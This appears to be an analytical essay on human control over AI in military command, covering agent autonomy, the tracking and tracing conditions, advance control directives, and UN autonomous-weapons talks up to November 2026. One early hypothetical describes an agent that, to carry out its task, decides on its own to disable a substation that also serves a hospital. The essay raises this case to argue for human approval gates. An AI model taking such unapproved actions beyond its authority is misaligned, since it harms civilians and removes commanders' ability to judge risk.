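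Pfaff is probably right that the thinking is spread across a network, but authority need not spread with it. Three officers can work out a plan together, with no record of who thought of what, and still only one of them signs the order. The US Army War College's foreword to his monograph calls for systems that preserve responsibility and expose uncertainty, which would be pointless if responsibility could no longer be traced to anyone either. The harder question is whether the person who signs still understands enough to deserve the responsibility, since spreading the thinking widely may leave her with authority over a plan she can no longer follow.

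### What an agent may do without asking

In Clark and colleagues' design, software should not choose its own tasks. AI agents can now set themselves subtasks and pursue them, so this limit depends more on what people permit than on what the software can do. SCSP's *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), from an American policy group, defines an agent as software that makes decisions and takes actions towards goals "without constant human intervention". Scale AI, which sells such systems, advertises to NATO governments their ability to "plan, test, and execute multi-step actions under human authority". The buyer has to define what "under human authority" permits the software to do.

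The line between setting a task and choosing the means is hard to define, because the same action can be a means for one officer and a task for another. A general who wants supplies delivered may see taking a bridge as a means, while the colonel sees it as the goal and clearing the guards as the means. An agent told to clear the guards might decide that it first has to cut the lights on the bridge, and that the simplest way is to disable a substation that also serves a hospital. The agent has stayed within the task the colonel gave it, but it has also set a new task that she would have refused.

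Military staffs already deal with this. American officers learn to look for implied tasks, which an order does not mention but which must be done to carry it out. The major might well propose cutting the lights, but he would ask the colonel before anyone touched the substation, and she would ask what else was on the same power line. An agent that lists its subtasks and waits for approval is doing the major's job, while one that acts on them at once has taken over the colonel's role in judging the risk, whether or not it has any legal authority.

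The colonel could let the agent start some subtasks on its own initiative, such as moving a drone for a better view, and require approval for anything that uses force, affects civilians or takes units from another task. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* warns of a drift towards arrangements in which people follow the machine. It suggests a similar but broader rule, which would allow such arrangements only below the strategic level and only when someone has deliberately chosen them.

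A written rule may not be enough to ensure human judgement. The Modern War Institute objects that current American policy demands such judgement without supplying a mechanism for it, so nothing built into a system that can act guarantees that anyone will exercise it. An army could build the mechanism into the network. The drones and mortars could accept the agent's orders for observation but require a code from the colonel before they fire or cut a power line. The agent could then plan to disable the substation and write the order, but could not carry it out without the colonel's code.

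## What arms-control debates mean by human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call their standard "meaningful human control", and they use "control" differently from soldiers. If a drone will not fire until a colonel enters a code, a person still takes part in the decision, but the campaigners would also ask what the colonel knew when she entered it.

### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on UK policy towards fully autonomous weapons. The group later explained that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The word "meaningful" covers its second claim, that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon.

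Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared campaigners' statements with weapons armies already used, and found three components of meaningful human control. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers have tested the weapon and armies have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively. The testing and training have to happen long before any attack.

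Many supporters of a ban expected autonomous weapons to fail such a standard, but some older weapons may fail it too. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, concludes that automation has made human control "effectively meaningless" in some situations. The soldiers who operate these systems are under lawful command and may have the authority to stop a launch, but they can lack the time or information to judge whether they should.

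### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in a 2018 article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control what they do when their actions come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a system, which for them includes people and procedures as well as machines.

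The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

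Suppose the colonel orders her planning software to stop enemy reinforcements from reaching the bridge. The software proposes that a drone bomb the lead truck at 3.40, where the road narrows beside a farm. She approves the plan. At 3.38 a family fleeing the fighting pulls their car in behind the truck.

The system passes the tracking test if it responds to the car as the colonel's reasons require. The drone might recognise the car and wait, or a soldier watching the video might call off the attack. The system fails if the drone looks only for trucks and nobody is watching. It fails even on a night when no car appears, because it would have bombed the truck if one had. A good result is therefore weak evidence of tracking. Testers would have to put cars into many simulated attacks and count how often the system held back.

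Tracing requires one person to both understand the weapon and recognize their own responsibility for its use. The colonel knows that she will have to answer for the attack, but she may not know that the drone often mistakes cars for trucks at night. An engineer at the manufacturer may know the exact error rate but never have thought of himself as responsible for a bombing. In that case, neither of them meets the condition. The army could fix this by teaching the colonel about the drone's errors before she uses it.

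A system can meet one condition and fail the other. An anti-vehicle mine can meet the tracing condition, since the soldier who lays it may fully understand what it does and accept responsibility for it, but it fails the tracking condition because it will explode under a school bus as readily as under an army truck. A drone that reliably held fire around civilians, using a program that nobody involved understood, would meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing one.

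Neither condition requires anyone to approve the attack at the last moment. The colonel's approval could help meet both, but only if she used it to examine the plan. The account is therefore more demanding than a rule that a human must press the button. It is also more permissive, since a well-understood weapon could in principle meet both conditions after losing contact with its operators.

The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The colonel may think the bridge is worth some risk to the farm, while her superior may disagree, and the farmer has reasons of his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to follow the "relevant" reasons, so someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. The two conditions also do not specify how well a system must perform to meet them. If the drone held back in 92 of 100 simulated attacks with a car present, an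 army would need a further argument that 92 was enough.

### The same word in two debates

Arms-control writers use "control" to mean human judgement about an attack and responsibility for its results, which soldiers would mostly call command. This meaning does not quite match any of the three military senses of "control". When soldiers speak of control as an activity, they usually mean regulating forces, which machines can do in part.

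"Machine control" can therefore sound like a breach of the standard, though it need not be one. Suppose the colonel studies the drone's pictures, asks about the farm and decides to attack the truck. Software then picks a route that keeps the drone clear of the artillery and sets the minute of the attack. In military terms, a machine has controlled much of the operation. A campaigner could still accept that the colonel had meaningful control if she understood the weapon and somebody could stop it when the car appeared.

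"Human command" can mislead in the other direction, because having a commander does not prove that she controlled the attack in the arms-control sense. If the colonel approves forty attacks in ten minutes without reading them, she still passes the authority test for command, because she holds lawful authority over the drones. But she also closely resembles the person in Article 36's second claim, who presses the button because the computer indicates a target.

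Replacing "control" with "command" would not solve the problem. Command includes much that is unrelated to any single attack, such as training troops and keeping up their morale. Meaningful human control depends partly on engineering, such as whether a drone behaves predictably, which a commander may have had no say in. The US directive on autonomous weapons largely avoids the difficulty by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, though it leaves open what counts as appropriate.

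### Moving human control earlier

Three proposals join the two vocabularies by looking for control well before the moment of attack.

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who studied how armed forces choose and attack targets, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the person who releases the weapon. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target or know much about why it was chosen. Other people have already set the objectives, studied the target, checked its surroundings and chosen the bomb. NATO divides the targeting process into six phases, from the commander's guidance to an assessment of the results. Ekelhof concludes that people exercise control as an organisation, across the whole process.

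This describes military practice much better than one soldier at a button does. But control spread over many people can leave nobody with enough of it. The analyst who approved the farm road as a target may have assumed that the pilot would look for civilians, while the pilot assumed that the analyst had already done so. Tracing would then fail even though people took part in every phase. CSBA's planning software strengthens this objection because it would take over much of three phases: matching weapons to targets, assigning forces and planning the mission. Ekelhof found human control in the work people do across the phases, so her argument supports human control only to the extent that people still do that work.

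Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher on the ethics of autonomous systems, proposes "meaningful human command" instead. Her model is the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" before an operation, with time to consult lawyers and engineers. It would authorise an autonomous system to act in specified circumstances, including those that developed too quickly for a person to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay alert. The colonel might allow the drone to attack trucks on the road between 3.00 and 5.00, but only if it had detected no civilians within 200 metres.

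Devitt's proposal lets the commander make the judgement when she has time to do so, and leaves a record of what she decided. The medical comparison is limited, however, because patients use a directive to decide what happens to their own bodies, whereas the colonel would be deciding what happens to other people, who have not consented. Doctors can also interpret a patient's directive, or ask the family, when it doesn't fit the case. A drone without a radio link would have to apply the colonel's words itself, and the enemy would have good reason to create a situation those words did not cover, for example by parking its trucks just over 200 metres from a refugee camp.

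In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that final human approval comes too late. By then, algorithms have already positioned forces and ranked targets, and the person can choose only from the options that remain. Requiring approval at every earlier step would lose the machine's speed. Annett and Giordano instead propose "synthesized command and control", which would build the commander's preferences into the software from the start, as limits and weights that shape everything it does.

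The model uses ideas from signal processing. It treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, *A*(*f*), where *f* is the frequency of change. The slow components reflect lasting matters such as the commander's intent, and the fast ones are reactions to events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), sets how much each component contributes to the system's actual behaviour, *S*(*f*). If the weights multiply the components, as in an ordinary filter, then *S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

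Suppose a drone's steady tendency to watch the road has a strength of 1.0, and its tendency to chase anything that moves has a strength of 0.8. With a weight of 1 on slow behaviour and 0.25 on fast behaviour, watching stays at 1.0 and chasing drops to 0.2, so the drone now mostly watches the road.

Speed is a poor guide to moral importance. When the family's car pulls in behind the truck, the drone must call off the attack at once. A low weight on fast reactions would weaken both this reaction and the drone's tendency to chase, and a high weight would allow both. Programmers could add a separate rule that the drone must always stop for civilians, and Annett and Giordano do say the software should follow rules of engagement. But then the rule would protect the family, and the weighting by frequency would add little.

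In an earlier article, *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (2025), Annett and Giordano themselves warned that an AI system may do something nobody programmed or expected, which they called "insubordination by algorithm". This is also an objection to their proposal, because building in preferences early does not rule out such behaviour and leaves fewer people watching for it. They recognise that responsibility would extend to the design of the system as well as individual decisions. The colonel could hardly answer for that design unless she had helped to set the weights or at least understood them. The later article reports no trial of the model.

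### What governments have agreed to

The 2025 *Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems* refers to both control and command. Its signatories promise not to let an autonomous weapon make life-and-death decisions while "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" (quoted in Ellis's 2025 conference slides, *What are all these people doing here?*).

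The "and" makes this promise ambiguous. The signatories could be rejecting any weapon that lacks either human control or a chain of command, or only weapons that lack both. A drone that an officer lawfully launched but nobody could then influence would break the promise on the first reading but might not on the second. The word "completely" could also allow weapons under very little control.

The Paris promise covers decisions by weapons, so it does not obviously restrict planning software. Ellis, who thinks research on AI in command and control has been too cautious, proposes a thought experiment in which a headquarters has no people and computers do all the staff work. He counts leadership, legal responsibility and ethical judgement among the difficulties. If a human commander elsewhere still decided on every attack, such a headquarters might be consistent with the promise on either reading.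 Whether she controlled the attacks in Article 36's sense would depend on how well she could examine what the headquarters sent her.

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This was close enough to the campaigners' phrase that one delegation at consultations in January 2026 wanted to prohibit systems that allowed for neither, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks.

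Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) records that the draft also referred to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the draft's recognition that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. In the same speech, the coalition came close to stating the tracing condition when it argued that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, and that this depends partly on users understanding how a system functions.

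The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A United Nations transcript of their closing session suggests that the wording had changed, since Türkiye's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". On a strict reading, "human" applies only to judgement in this version, whereas in the December version it naturally applies to both judgement and control. A state could then argue that a machine may exercise control as long as a person exercises judgement, which comes close to human command and machine control. Nothing in the transcript shows that the experts intended this.

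Türkiye also stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It wanted weapons to remain able to operate on their own within limits a person had authorised beforehand, for example when navigating or protecting themselves. Devitt's advance directives would fit that position fairly well.

The report's description of an autonomous weapon raises a different problem for a force made of many small units. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the description as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The group's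 chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought the new wording meant the same thing. Aurel Sari, who wrote the article, doubts this because parts can operate together in a much looser arrangement. In a network, one sensor may find the target tonight and another tomorrow, so it may not be possible to list the weapon's parts in advance.

CSBA's kill web is a network of this kind. Sari points out that equipment that is not itself a weapon might need a legal review merely because it could feed into an autonomous attack. The planning software could be an example. It would be hard to exempt such equipment without creating a loophole, because an army could then put the part that chooses targets in a separate computer and declare that the drone was not autonomous.

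In den Bosch also explained that a human choice of targets takes a system outside the description only if the people planning the attack picked out the particular group of targets themselves. If the colonel's staff identify three trucks and send a drone to destroy them, they have made that choice. If they tell the drone to destroy any military truck it finds on the road, the drone selects targets within a class, and the description still covers it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the July draft of this description workable and urged states not to narrow it.

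Governments disagreed about how much the report achieved. A transcript from the following week, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced late changes and that the experts had deleted important paragraphs. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide its form. Under that approach, one army could require an officer to study every target, another could require only a signature on the night's plan, and both could claim human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

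States took up that question at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The Red Cross was still using the campaigners' phrase during the conference, in the headline of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating new rules. Magnus Løvold, who writes for a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Under the text on the screen at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

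The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to draw up an instrument by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the convention, and any one of them can block a decision. A definition of human control that all of them accept will probably have to leave much to each army's own rules.
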